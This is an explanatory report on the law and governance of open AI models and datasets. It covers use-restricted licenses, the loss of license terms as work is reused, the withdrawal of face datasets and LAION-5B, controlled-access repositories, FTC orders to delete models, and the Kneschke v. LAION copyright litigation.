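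Stable Diffusion's license forbids using the model to harass people, but users have openly made sexual images of real people with it. Henderson and Lemley (2025) report in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that no model developer had sought damages or a court order for a breach of such terms, although some had suspended accounts on their own services. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of real people. The case relied on California's law on unfair business practices, so it did not depend on the models' licenses.

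### Would a court enforce the terms?

An open-source license usually gets its force from copyright. Copying a program without permission infringes the author's copyright, and the license gives permission on certain conditions. People who break those conditions can infringe the copyright even if they never signed anything. An American appeals court accepted this reasoning for software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008).

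Henderson and Lemley doubt that a copyright license can restrict the use of model weights, because copyright in the United States requires a human author. Developers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to someone who instructs a commissioned artist, and does not treat the prompter as the author of the picture. Henderson and Lemley think that a developer who trains a model has, if anything, less control over each number than the prompter has over the picture. Weights are also functional, since they specify how to turn an input into an output, and copyright does not protect a procedure or method of operation.

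A reasonable argument for copyright in model weights is that courts protect the binary code of compiled programs, which no human writes or reads either, and that people who download a model copy the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not a translation of anything a human wrote. A developer might also claim copyright in the training data as a collection, but developers usually gather that data automatically and do not own most of it, and American law has no general right in databases. Scholars have raised similar doubts about Canadian and European law, and no court has settled the matter.

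If weights have no copyright, nobody needs a license to copy them, and users lose no rights when the license ends. The developer then has to rely on contract, which *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) describes as a workaround for gaps in copyright.

A contract requires agreement. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out that most licenses appear as a small link beside the files, and that using the files is treated as accepting the terms. American courts have often refused to enforce terms presented this way unless the user had fair notice of them. A developer can make its license more likely to be enforceable by requiring people to click to accept it before downloading, as Meta does.

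Clicking to accept a license binds only the person who clicks. If an engineer accepts the speech model's license and uploads a copy elsewhere without it, someone who downloads that copy hasn't agreed to the terms. The same was true of people who downloaded LLaMA after the 2023 leak. The developer might sue the engineer for failing to pass on the terms, but this wouldn't stop the person who downloaded the copy from using it. Courts have sometimes held that terms bind the next owner of a piece of software, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that weights are property to which such terms could attach.

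Federal copyright law is a further obstacle because it overrides some contract claims that amount to controlling copying. American courts disagree about which claims it overrides. Henderson and Lemley expect terms on responsible use to fare better than bans on training rival models. A term against impersonating real people, for instance, protects privacy more than it controls copying. They think some narrow terms could be enforceable against a user who actually agreed to them.

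A developer can also undermine its own restrictions by publishing a model under Apache 2.0 and posting a list of forbidden uses separately, as Alibaba does with Qwen. Chae and colleagues explain that the Apache license gives broad permission to use the work, does not require users to accept the license, and sets out all the conditions for redistributing the work. That leaves little room for a separate policy. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* avoids the conflict by making Meta's use policy part of the agreement.

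Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache for models that would include a use policy and cover "other relevant rights" as well as intellectual property. This would remove the contradiction, but it couldn't give a developer rights that the law doesn't recognise. They accept that lawsuits will often be impractical, and suggest other measures:

- Websites could make users acknowledge the risks before downloading.
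- Communities could report misuse.
- Platforms could remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

None of these affects a copy on a private disk, though removing a model from a platform makes it harder for new users to find.

Legislation can give a license more force. California's AI Transparency Act covers certain systems that generate images, video or audio. A provider that licenses such a system must require licensees to preserve its ability to mark output as AI-generated. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the statute, so it does not depend on whether copyright protects the weights. Henderson and Lemley would go further and have legislation, rather than companies' terms, define which uses of AI are unacceptable.

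### Terms that disappear between copies

Later users cannot follow a restriction they never see. If nine in ten people who share a model include its terms, about 59% of copies will still have them after being passed on five times (0.9^5).

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) measured how well terms much simpler than use restrictions are preserved when work is reused. They traced datasets to the models trained on them and then to applications that used those models. The main audit covered cases in which all three had MIT, Apache or BSD labels. Under these licenses, people who share a work must include the license text and keep the copyright notice.

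From the start, 96.5% of 1,015 datasets and 95.8% of 4,077 models lacked the full license text. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations, seven had both.

Jewitt and colleagues think the design of the websites partly explains the difference. The applications were on GitHub, where programmers usually put a license file in the main folder. Hugging Face encourages people to record the license as a label on the model's description page, and many add the label but no license file.

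The researchers then checked whether notices survived when the original dataset or model had complete documents. Of 58 links between such a dataset and a model trained on it, 16 (27.59%) kept the dataset's notice. Of 2,104 links between such a model and an application, 121 (5.75%) kept the model's notice. The first percentage is imprecise because it is based on only 58 links. The researchers could also trace only a small part of the field, because just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face named their training data.

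Jewitt and colleagues warn that people who reuse a work without its license text may not be covered by the license, and so have no permission under ordinary copyright. If Henderson and Lemley are right about weights, this danger is smaller for models than for code or datasets of original writing.

The audit shows that most people fail to include a text file, which is easier than complying with a restriction on use. It does not show how often people break or remove such restrictions, because none of the three licenses contains any. People might take more care with a ban on surveillance than with a copyright notice they consider a formality. But even a careful user has to know that the ban exists, and Henderson and Lemley report that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licenses.

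In a 2025 study, LG AI Research used an AI system to trace datasets back through their sources and compare the license terms. Of 2,852 datasets whose own licenses seemed to allow commercial use, it judged 605, or about 21%, safe for commercial use once it had taken the sources into account. This suggests that use restrictions, such as bans on commercial use, often disappear when somebody repackages data. Because the study compared only licenses, it could not show how many companies had used the data in breach of the original terms.

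### The objection to restricting uses

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects to restrictions on use even when they work. Its definition bars licenses from discriminating against a field of activity, such as business or genetic research. The Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes four freedoms: to use, study, modify and share a work without asking the rights holder's permission. By this standard, neither RAIL nor the Llama license is open source. Releasing only the weights also falls short, whatever the license, because people cannot fully study a model without its training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it.

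The rule also has practical benefits. A programmer can combine hundreds of open-source components without checking whether each author approves of the finished product. If every component had its own list of forbidden uses, somebody would have to read them all, and some components could not legally be combined. For example, the GPL, the best-known copyleft license, forbids adding restrictions, while RAIL requires people to pass its restrictions on.

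Use policies also let private companies decide what counts as acceptable. Chae and colleagues cite the view that such limits are justified only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. A ban on child abuse material easily meets that test, unlike a ban on medical advice. Henderson and Lemley think blanket bans on using AI for diagnosis could do harm if they became widespread.

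Supporters of use restrictions reply that some developers would otherwise publish nothing. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) credits RAIL licenses with enabling the release of models such as BLOOM. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had used these licenses and heard repeatedly about a tension between wanting to share and worrying about misuse.

This argument can count for or against the licenses. If the model is fairly safe and the license reassures a nervous developer enough to release it, the public gains a useful tool. If the model is dangerous and the developer releases it because the license forbids the worst uses, the license has increased the risk, since criminals will ignore it. Henderson and Lemley warn of this false sense of security.

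### Users who have something to lose

A license has more influence over a company with a known address and money to lose. Suppose a company wants to sell crime-prediction software built on BLOOM to police forces. BigScience's license forbids that use, and the company's lawyers, investors and customers can read it. Henderson and Lemley accept that a company may follow terms it could probably defeat in court to avoid a long and expensive case. They have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms.

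Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, treats the license as the "threshold issue" when a company considers an open-weight model. It advises companies to confirm the license permits their planned use and to trace the history of any model that someone else has modified. The guide shows what lawyers tell their clients, so it is weaker evidence of what companies do than a study of their behavior would be.

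Even well-known companies can neglect easier duties, such as giving credit. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* describes two cases from March 2026. The coding company Cursor launched a product built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without crediting it, and the Japanese company Rakuten released a model based on one of DeepSeek's after deleting the original license file. Neither case involved a forbidden use, but both came to light because the products were public and the companies prominent. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, adds that many businesses use open models through cloud services. The duties still exist in theory, but the customer may never see the license.

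Universities can lose money and reputation by breaking a license, so restrictions may deter research that most people would want. Llama's policy forbids removing the model's safeguards, and Henderson and Lemley found no exception for good-faith research in the Llama 3.2 version. A university team that wanted to repeat OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss on Llama would have to train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The university's lawyers could reasonably advise against this, even though a criminal could do the same training without asking anyone.

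## What happens to datasets after release

An owner who regrets publishing a dataset can stop distributing it, which goes further than any license. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined how much this achieves by studying 946 papers that cited three collections of images of people, or datasets and models made from those collections.

### Three collections of images

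Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), released in 2007, is a set of faces from news photographs for measuring how well software recognises whether two pictures show the same person. In 2016, Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M, which had about 10 million images of people they called celebrities. DukeMTMC, released the same year, was video of people on Duke University's campus for testing software that follows a person from one camera to the next.

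In 2019, investigations by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace and by the *Financial Times* found that many of the "celebrities" in MS-Celeb-1M were fairly ordinary people. Nobody had asked the people in it or in DukeMTMC for consent, and companies tied to mass surveillance had used both datasets in research. The creators took both datasets offline that April.

Peng and colleagues collected the papers that cited each dataset or its best-known derivatives. They sampled a fifth of the papers for the two withdrawn datasets, and Peng read each one to see what data it used. The table shows the results for 2020, the year after the withdrawals.

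| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Uses of the original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Uses of derived datasets | 17 | 72 |
| Uses of models trained on it | 26 | 0 |
| Copies of the original still online | Yes, on at least two sites | None found |

Scaling up from the sample gives roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in a single year. The researchers could not find a copy of the original DukeMTMC anywhere, so removing it seems to have worked. But the removal made little difference, because 63 of the 73 DukeMTMC uses in the sample were of DukeMTMC-ReID, a cropped version that stayed online.

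Some of this research may have begun before April 2019, and some scientists may not have heard about the withdrawals. But the researchers missed some derivatives and did not count use outside published research, so the true totals are probably higher. They also could not know how many papers would have used the data if it had stayed available, so the study does not show that withdrawal had no effect.

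The owners gave people little reason to stop using the data, and neither asked them to. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed its data "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised in Duke's student newspaper for breaking the ethics board's rules by filming outdoors and sharing the data without protections, but the dataset's website simply disappeared.

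*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compares six datasets that their owners had withdrawn or partly removed. Someone uploaded one of them, MS-Celeb-1M, to a file-sharing site within two months of its removal. Only the creators of Tiny Images, a collection with racist labels and offensive pictures, asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Tiny Images kept circulating anyway, so a clear notice is not enough by itself.

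### Derivatives and lost terms

Peng and colleagues found 41 derivatives of the three datasets, counting types of trained model as well as new datasets. They judged that 21 enabled a new application that raised ethical questions. One added masks to the faces in LFW, which helps software recognise people who cover their faces, perhaps to stay anonymous. Seven derivatives added labels, including race, gender and "attractiveness". A derivative can take much less work to make than a new dataset. As far as the researchers could tell, software could have produced DukeMTMC-ReID automatically from the original video and its labels.

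MS-Celeb-1M's license allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited distributing the dataset or its derivatives. The researchers nevertheless found 21 GitHub repositories that offered models trained on it. Only three kept the non-commercial term. Nine had permissive licenses that allow commercial use, and nine had no license at all. The study's summary counts all 18 as commercially licensed. That count is too high, because publishing something without a license does not ordinarily give anyone permission to sell it.

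Derived datasets kept the term more often than models did. Four of the seven datasets derived from MS-Celeb-1M had it, as did all four derived from DukeMTMC that the researchers could check. People may have thought a dataset's terms do not apply to models trained on it. In online discussions the researchers collected, one programmer wrote that nearly everyone assumes this because the alternative would be "extremely inconvenient". Representatives of two popular programming tools, Keras and PyTorch, suggested that commercial use of such models was generally acceptable but would not give an official answer. Peng and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal.

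A license term could fail to prevent the main danger even if everyone obeyed it. DukeMTMC's license banned commercial use, but a government's surveillance system can be noncommercial.

### Objections ten years later

LFW's creators added a warning to its website in 2019, twelve years after releasing the dataset. They wrote that nobody should use LFW to conclude that a program was suitable for commercial purposes, partly because the dataset did not represent many groups of people well. In 2007 they had presented its diversity as a strength, since earlier collections mostly contained pictures taken in laboratories. Face recognition then worked too poorly to sell widely. By the time of the study, four companies were advertising their products' scores on LFW.

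ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was released in 2009. In 2019, researchers showed that its labels for people included racist and misogynistic slurs, and its owners removed more than 600,000 images.

LFW is a good argument for judging a dataset again after release, because a reviewer in 2007 could hardly have tested commercial systems that did not yet exist. ImageNet is a weaker argument, because the slurs in its labels were already offensive in 2009 and anyone who read the labels could have found them. Peng and colleagues suggest that researchers had less incentive to look then, since critical work was harder to publish and the public paid less attention to datasets.

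### Who looks after a dataset

Peng and colleagues propose that creators, users and publishers share the work of supervising a dataset throughout its life, which they call stewardship. They separate responsibility from blame, so a conference might be responsible for preventing a harm it did not cause.

Creators would keep checking for misuse and update the terms. They could approve some kinds of derivatives in advance and require permission for the rest. The hearing laboratory, for example, might let anyone remove background noise but ask to be consulted before someone labels the recordings by speaker. Users would follow the terms and state which version they used. Conference committees would ask authors to justify their choice of dataset and check whether its owner had withdrawn it.

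University ethics boards are poorly placed to do this instead. Under US federal rules, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study. Many image datasets also fall outside the official definition of research on human subjects.

Stewardship takes time, and dataset creators told the researchers that their work was already undervalued. It also requires people to know where a dataset has gone. None of the 38 datasets in the analysis had a permanent identifier, and only six of 60 sampled papers listed where to get the data. The proposal relies on people being willing to cooperate and doesn't cover malicious users, so it could have helped the hearing laboratory's cleaning group but could not have stopped the voice-cloning stranger.

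### What has changed since 2021

Conferences have adopted part of the proposal. CVPR (2021), a leading computer vision conference, added advice on withdrawn datasets to its reviewer guidelines that November. Under its 2026 guidelines, reviewers should examine the use of such a dataset very closely and report it to the organisers, but its use is not by itself grounds for rejection. Reviewers also may not require authors to test their methods on withdrawn data. This removes one reason for using it, because authors often run a standard test to satisfy a reviewer. For datasets still in circulation, CVPR encourages authors to check whether the people in them consented, but does not require it.

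No later study has repeated the original count with the same method. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects on GitHub using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the earlier 21. It searched for the dataset by name, whereas Peng and colleagues started from types of model known to use it and followed links from papers. The lower number could reflect a weaker search. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports that people still frequently redistribute withdrawn face datasets. It also finds that some datasets of artificial faces now work as well as certain datasets of real faces for training software, which could give researchers a better reason to stop using withdrawn datasets than a notice does.

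*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found that there was still no standard process for withdrawing a dataset. It recommends leaving a permanent page where the data used to be, with the reasons for the withdrawal and instructions for people who have copies.

Journals already do something similar when they retract a paper. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found about a third of 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of academic papers for training language models. For 79% of a checked sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Journals usually retract papers because they are unreliable, not because reading them is dangerous or illegitimate, but the same problem would arise with a dangerous paper.

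### MegaFace and LAION-5B

Sharing links instead of files can give an owner some control after release. Yahoo did this in 2014 when it published a list of about 100 million photographs and videos from Flickr, its photo-sharing site. If an owner later deleted a picture or made it private, its link would stop working.

Researchers at the University of Washington used Flickr photographs to build MegaFace, whose main training set had 4.7 million pictures of about 672,000 people. They distributed copies of the pictures, so deleting one from Flickr did not remove it from MegaFace. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that MegaFace might violate an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting data about people's faces. The university later stopped distributing the dataset, saying that the project had met its goals and was a burden to maintain. Luccioni and colleagues found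 that people were still sharing and using it.

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of links to about 5.85 billion images with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 entries that it suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION took the dataset offline.

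In August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. It had removed 2,236 links by checking the dataset against lists of suspected child sexual abuse material supplied by child-protection organisations. That was about one link in 2.6 million, so ordinary spot checks would probably have missed them. People with the old version could compare it with the new one and remove the same entries.

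The cleaned list could not change a model that developers had already trained. The Stanford report recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. The company Runway removed version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page that August, but other people had copies.

Withdrawing a dataset also makes it harder for outsiders to examine. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) criticised an earlier LAION collection for pornography and racist stereotypes, yet argued that closing datasets after an audit is often a step backwards. Outsiders could examine LAION's data because it was public, whereas many companies train models on collections that nobody else can inspect. Re-LAION-5B keeps most of the data available for researchers to study.

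### Committees and secure environments

Medical repositories have tried to keep more control from the start. Many use a data access committee, which decides who may use a dataset and for what. An applicant describes a project, and the committee checks whether it fits what the participants agreed to. If the hearing laboratory's volunteers had consented only to research on hearing, the committee could approve the hearing-aid engineers and refuse a company that wanted to sell artificial voices.

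Standard codes can make this quicker. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which sets standards for sharing genetic data, has codes for common consent terms, such as general research or research on a particular disease. Software can compare these codes with a request and leave the difficult cases to people.

At NIH in the United States, approval usually lasts a year, after which researchers must renew it or close the project and destroy the data. The agency can also change the rules for everyone, as it did in 2025 when it barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled repositories. A draft policy from NIH (2025) would extend controlled access to more of the human data from NIH-supported research, including facial images, according to COSSA's *NIH Requests Public Input on New Human Data Protection Policies*. The policy would not have covered MS-Celeb-1M, which a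 company made from pictures on the web.

As with IBBIS, a committee that sends out copies of a dataset has to rely on the recipients' promises. A secure environment like the one proposed for hazardous pathogen data reduces this reliance. In OpenSAFELY, a British secure environment for patients' medical records, researchers write their programs using made-up data, and the system publishes a log of what it has run on the real records.

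The final check works well for a table of averages, because a person can see whether a row describes only two patients. Nobody can read the weights of a large model in the same way.

### UK Biobank

UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data from about half a million volunteers, has long required researchers to apply for access. But in April 2026, sellers listed participants' data on commercial websites, including Xianyu, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. The data had no names attached, but someone can sometimes still identify people by combining records.

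Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the case to argue that reviewing applicants before giving them access is not enough. They want institutions to answer for what happens to the data they receive, and repositories to keep monitoring its use. Audit logs help only if someone has the authority to act on them. Inoue and Viberg Johansson do not object to sharing data with companies or foreign researchers.

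In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank would reopen in stages. UK Biobank planned to check researchers' identities and qualifications and how well their institutions manage data. It also promised more active monitoring and stronger penalties. These changes combine stricter approval at the start with continued supervision. The interruption also affected researchers who had followed the rules.

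UK Biobank had started moving research onto its own online platform several years earlier, but the move could not recover files people had already downloaded.

The British government has also become more involved, setting out in July 2026 what it expects of organisations that give approved users access to genetic data (Department of Health and Social Care, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, 2026).

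### Asking participants again

Dynamic consent lets participants decide for themselves how their data is used, rather than having a committee decide on their behalf. Each participant has an online account, and the repository asks for permission before using the data for a new purpose. The CHRIS study, a long-running health study in northern Italy, has used this approach since 2011.

How much of a dataset can be reused depends heavily on how the repository treats people who don't reply. Suppose the hearing laboratory asks 400 volunteers whether a developer may use their recordings to make artificial voices for people who cannot speak, and 240 reply, of whom 228 agree. The developer can use 228 people's recordings if the laboratory treats silence as refusal, or 388 if it treats silence as consent. The rule about silence therefore affects 160 people's recordings, far more than the 12 excluded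 by objections.

Treating silence as refusal respects the volunteers better, but the people who reply may be younger or healthier than those who don't, which could distort the research. Frequent requests may also lead people to agree without reading them, as they often do with privacy policies. A volunteer who changes her mind can stop only the uses that the repository still controls. The laboratory can ask a developer to delete her recordings, but it has no simple way to remove what a model has already learned from them.

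### Permission that extends to the model

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on human genetic data from the agency's controlled repositories as a derivative of that data. Researchers may build such a model if the agency has approved that use, but they may share the weights only with collaborators who also have approval. They must delete both the model and the data when the project ends, unless they renew it. They may not paste controlled data into a public chatbot.

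NIH's rule is meant to protect the people whose data the repositories hold, because generative models can memorise parts of their training data and reveal them later. The rule goes much further than MS-Celeb-1M's license, whose terms people often omitted when they published a trained model. NIH requires recipients to have permission before they receive the weights, and a university that breaks the rule risks losing access to data its scientists need.

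NIH's limits on sharing and keeping models make it harder for other scientists to check a published result, since they cannot download the model and its makers may have had to delete it. AMIA (2026), an association for people who work with health information, urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments, so that scientists could test a model where it was trained. The limits also treat a model that reveals nothing about its training data the same as one that leaks whole records. NIH described the limits as a temporary pause and asked for public comments on how to replace them.

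### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can demand deletion even if the developer never agreed to it. In 2019, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to destroy the Facebook users' data it had obtained deceptively and any algorithms derived from that data.

In 2021, the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The agency alleged that Everalbum had misled people about its use of face recognition and kept their photographs after they closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those photographs and the face-recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. Without such an order, a company could delete the data it had wrongly used but keep the models, the most valuable thing it had made from that data.

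In 2023 the FTC reached a similar settlement with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, over cameras that had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the algorithms made from them, and tell outside companies that had received them to do the same. This can work if Rite Aid knows which companies received them.

An investigator first has to find out which data a model was trained on, and few developers publish that information. Deletion can also be out of proportion to the wrong. A developer may have trained a model on billions of lawful images and a few thousand unlawful ones, and it usually can't be certain of removing the influence of the unlawful ones without retraining the model. Retraining may be reasonable for a small face-recognition program but extremely expensive for a large model.

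Orders to delete models have worked best when companies had kept the models private. If Everalbum had published its weights, the settlement would have bound Everalbum but not anyone who had downloaded them. Peng and colleagues found that 20 of the 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M were still online after Microsoft withdrew the data.

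## Research exemptions and later commercial use

Everalbum and Rite Aid had to delete models because the Federal Trade Commission accused them of mistreating people's data. A regulator has fewer grounds to act when nobody broke a rule. Under a research exemption, a scientist may be able to copy photographs or reuse personal records without asking anyone. If the scientist publishes the result, a company can build a product from it and profit from work that it might have needed permission to do itself.

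A research exemption fixes permission early, based on what the researcher was doing at the time. The law that granted the exemption determines whether anyone judges that permission again when a company takes over the work.

### From LAION to Stable Diffusion

LAION, a German non-profit, made its LAION-5B dataset from an existing American collection of web addresses and picture descriptions. In the second half of 2021 it downloaded the pictures and used software to check whether each one matched its description. It discarded the poor matches and kept only the addresses and descriptions of the rest.

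A research group at LMU Munich, a public university, developed Stable Diffusion with the company Runway. They trained it on parts of LAION-5B, using about 150,000 processor-hours on computers that Stability AI provided. Stability AI had also helped pay for the computing used to build the dataset. When the weights came out in August 2022, anyone could download them free, but Stability AI also sold access to the model through its website. That October, Stability AI raised about $100 million.

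Andy Baio, an American writer and technologist, called this pattern "data laundering" in the autumn of 2022. In a passage quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022), Baio argued that leaving the collection and training to non-commercial groups "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability". Nobody yet knew whether training on copyrighted work was an infringement, but Baio thought a claim would be harder to win if the collecting and training had been non-commercial. Another of Baio's examples was Make-A-Video, a video generator that Meta had trained partly on about 10 million clips from the stock library Shutterstock. Oxford researchers had collected the clips, relying on a British copyright exception for non-commercial research.

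The word "laundering" suggests a plan to hide where something came from, which is unfair to LAION, since it published its list of addresses openly. But the charge does not depend on a plan. A company that had never heard of LAION in 2021 could download the dataset a year later and benefit from work done under the same research exemption. The more important question is whether the research status of creating the dataset protects a company that later uses it.

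### Who must respect an opt-out

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which means using software to find information such as patterns and trends in digital text or data. The analysis itself does not infringe copyright, but it usually involves copying each work, which normally requires permission.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums | Anyone |
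| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| Which works | Works to which they have lawful access | Works that are lawfully accessible |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes; for works online, the opt-out should be machine-readable |
| How long they may keep copies | As long as the research requires, including to check results | As long as the mining requires |

A research organisation is a university, an institute or another body whose main goal is research. It must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

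According to the directive's preamble, Article 3 involves no payment to owners because only research bodies can use the exception, and lawmakers therefore expected any harm to be minimal. That expectation is less reliable when a research body gives its results to everybody.

Suppose a website shows 10,000 photographs, and the owners of 3,000 have validly opted out. A company training an image generator may copy the other 7,000 under Article 4, while a university may copy all 10,000 for research. If the university publishes a list of links, as LAION did, a company that follows them makes its own copies and is still limited to the 7,000. But if the university trains a model on all 10,000 and publishes the weights, the company can use the model without copying any of the photographs, unless the weights contain recoverable copies.

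Baio's accusation therefore fits a published model better than a published list of links. Stable Diffusion involved both. Because Stability AI provided the computers for training, a court would first have to decide who made the copies and whether the university's exemption covered them.

### Kneschke v. LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, sued LAION for downloading a watermarked preview of one of his pictures from a picture agency's website. He asked for a court order to stop LAION from copying the photograph to make training datasets.

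The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim on September 27, 2024. It agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without permission, but held that the research exception allowed this. The court reasoned that research includes steps that only prepare for producing knowledge, as collecting data often does. It considered LAION's purpose non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away, regardless of what companies later did with it.

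Kneschke had also argued that the mining exceptions should not cover AI training, because a trained model can produce pictures that compete with a photographer's own. The judges distinguished creating a dataset from training a model on it and from using the model to make pictures. Nobody compiling the dataset could foresee how well the training would go or what the model would produce. If the legality of the downloads depended on those results, LAION could not have known in 2021 whether it was breaking the law.

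People who want to judge each use start from the same uncertainty about the future. The court dealt with it by judging each act on what people could know at the time. This is fair to LAION, but it helps photographers only if someone also judges the model training and the finished product.

### Why later commercial use did not matter

Hamburg's appeal court upheld the result on December 10, 2025. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), making the dataset was already applied research because LAION worked methodically, others could check its work, and the work was aimed at gaining knowledge later. Companies could also use the dataset, but the court found that this did not change the outcome because no company had a decisive influence over LAION. The judges considered commercial access an inherent part of open-source release, according to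 the Federal Court of Justice's summary, which CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, republished in *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

Kneschke pointed to LAION's links with industry. A company had supplied computing power, a $5,000 payment was connected with access to data, and some LAION members worked for firms such as Google and Stability AI. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the court did not think any of this gave a company control over LAION's research. Donations and outside funding did not make LAION commercial either. A company could presumably lose the benefit of the rule by directing the research and reserving the results for itself.

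Under this test, a research group that publishes its dataset for everyone at the same moment keeps its exemption even if a company controls the group, because no company gets preferential access. Open publication therefore makes the exemption safer for the researchers, even though it gives every company the results. The rule prevents a firm from using a laboratory it controls to obtain data that its rivals cannot have, but it was not designed to keep the data out of commercial products.

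Kneschke will not be paid for the use either. According to heise online's *AI Training*, the court said this was because the legislature chose to exempt such uses from payment.

### An opt-out that software could not read

The appeal court also held that LAION could use the general exception, which is open to companies but subject to opt-outs. The website of Kneschke's agency had barred access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". The judges accepted that Kneschke could rely on this opt-out, but found that it was not machine-readable when LAION made its copy.

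The regional court had leaned towards the opposite view, though it did not need to decide the question. It thought that developers who may build ever better text-reading models under the exception should also have to use such models to read an opt-out. It also noted that LAION's own software could already process picture descriptions in 2021.

The appeal court found that matching a short description to a picture did not show that software could interpret long terms of use. The agency's wording also never mentioned text and data mining, so a program would have had to infer that the ban covered it, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*. Kneschke argued that somebody could easily have written a suitable program in 2021, but the court rejected this because he had raised it too late.

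The court judged the opt-out by the technology available when LAION downloaded the picture, so Bird & Bird conclude that the same wording could be a valid opt-out today. They also note that the court left open whether developers must write their own software if ordinary tools cannot read an opt-out. A developer who follows a LAION link in 2026 makes a new copy, and would have to consider what software can read in 2026. The general exception is therefore partly late-bound, because the validity of an opt-out can change between one download and the next.

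The opt-out did not change the result for LAION, which could also rely on the research exception, but it could decide the case for a company without research status.

### The Federal Court of Justice

The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on September 3, 2026. According to AFP's report *Datensatz für KI-Training*, published by Unternehmen-Heute, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, stressed that the case concerned only the making of the dataset and that it did not matter whether anyone later trained a model on it. He confirmed that downloading the photograph copied it, so the remaining question was whether the copying was justified.

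Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not done data mining, since mining means analysing large amounts of data and LAION's software compared one picture with one description at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of mining, because it produced information about whether the picture and description matched. Kneschke's argument seems weak, because software that analyses billions of items usually has to process them individually or in small groups.

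Koch said the court would have to refer any open question about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which could delay a final answer for a long time. The news site Zeitgeistish reported on November 23 that the Federal Court would rule on December 17, 2026 (*Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026).

### Training as a separate act

Even a complete victory for LAION would not settle whether a company may train a model on the pictures. Bird & Bird read the appeal judgment as extending the general exception to training generative AI. The Federal Court's summary is narrower, because it describes the question of later training as irrelevant to the dataset.

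A Munich court had already treated the two acts separately in November 2025, in a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the general exception covers copying to compile training material but not copying during training. The court also held that a company running a language model is responsible for infringing answers to simple requests, although responsibility may shift to a user who deliberately provokes them. OpenAI's appeal is pending.

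On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, took a more favourable view of training in *Like Company v Google*. The case concerns a Hungarian publisher whose articles may have appeared in answers from Google's Gemini chatbot. Szpunar advised the court not to rule on the publisher's questions about training. According to *Abogado General Szpunar* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the kind of use the publisher's right covers.

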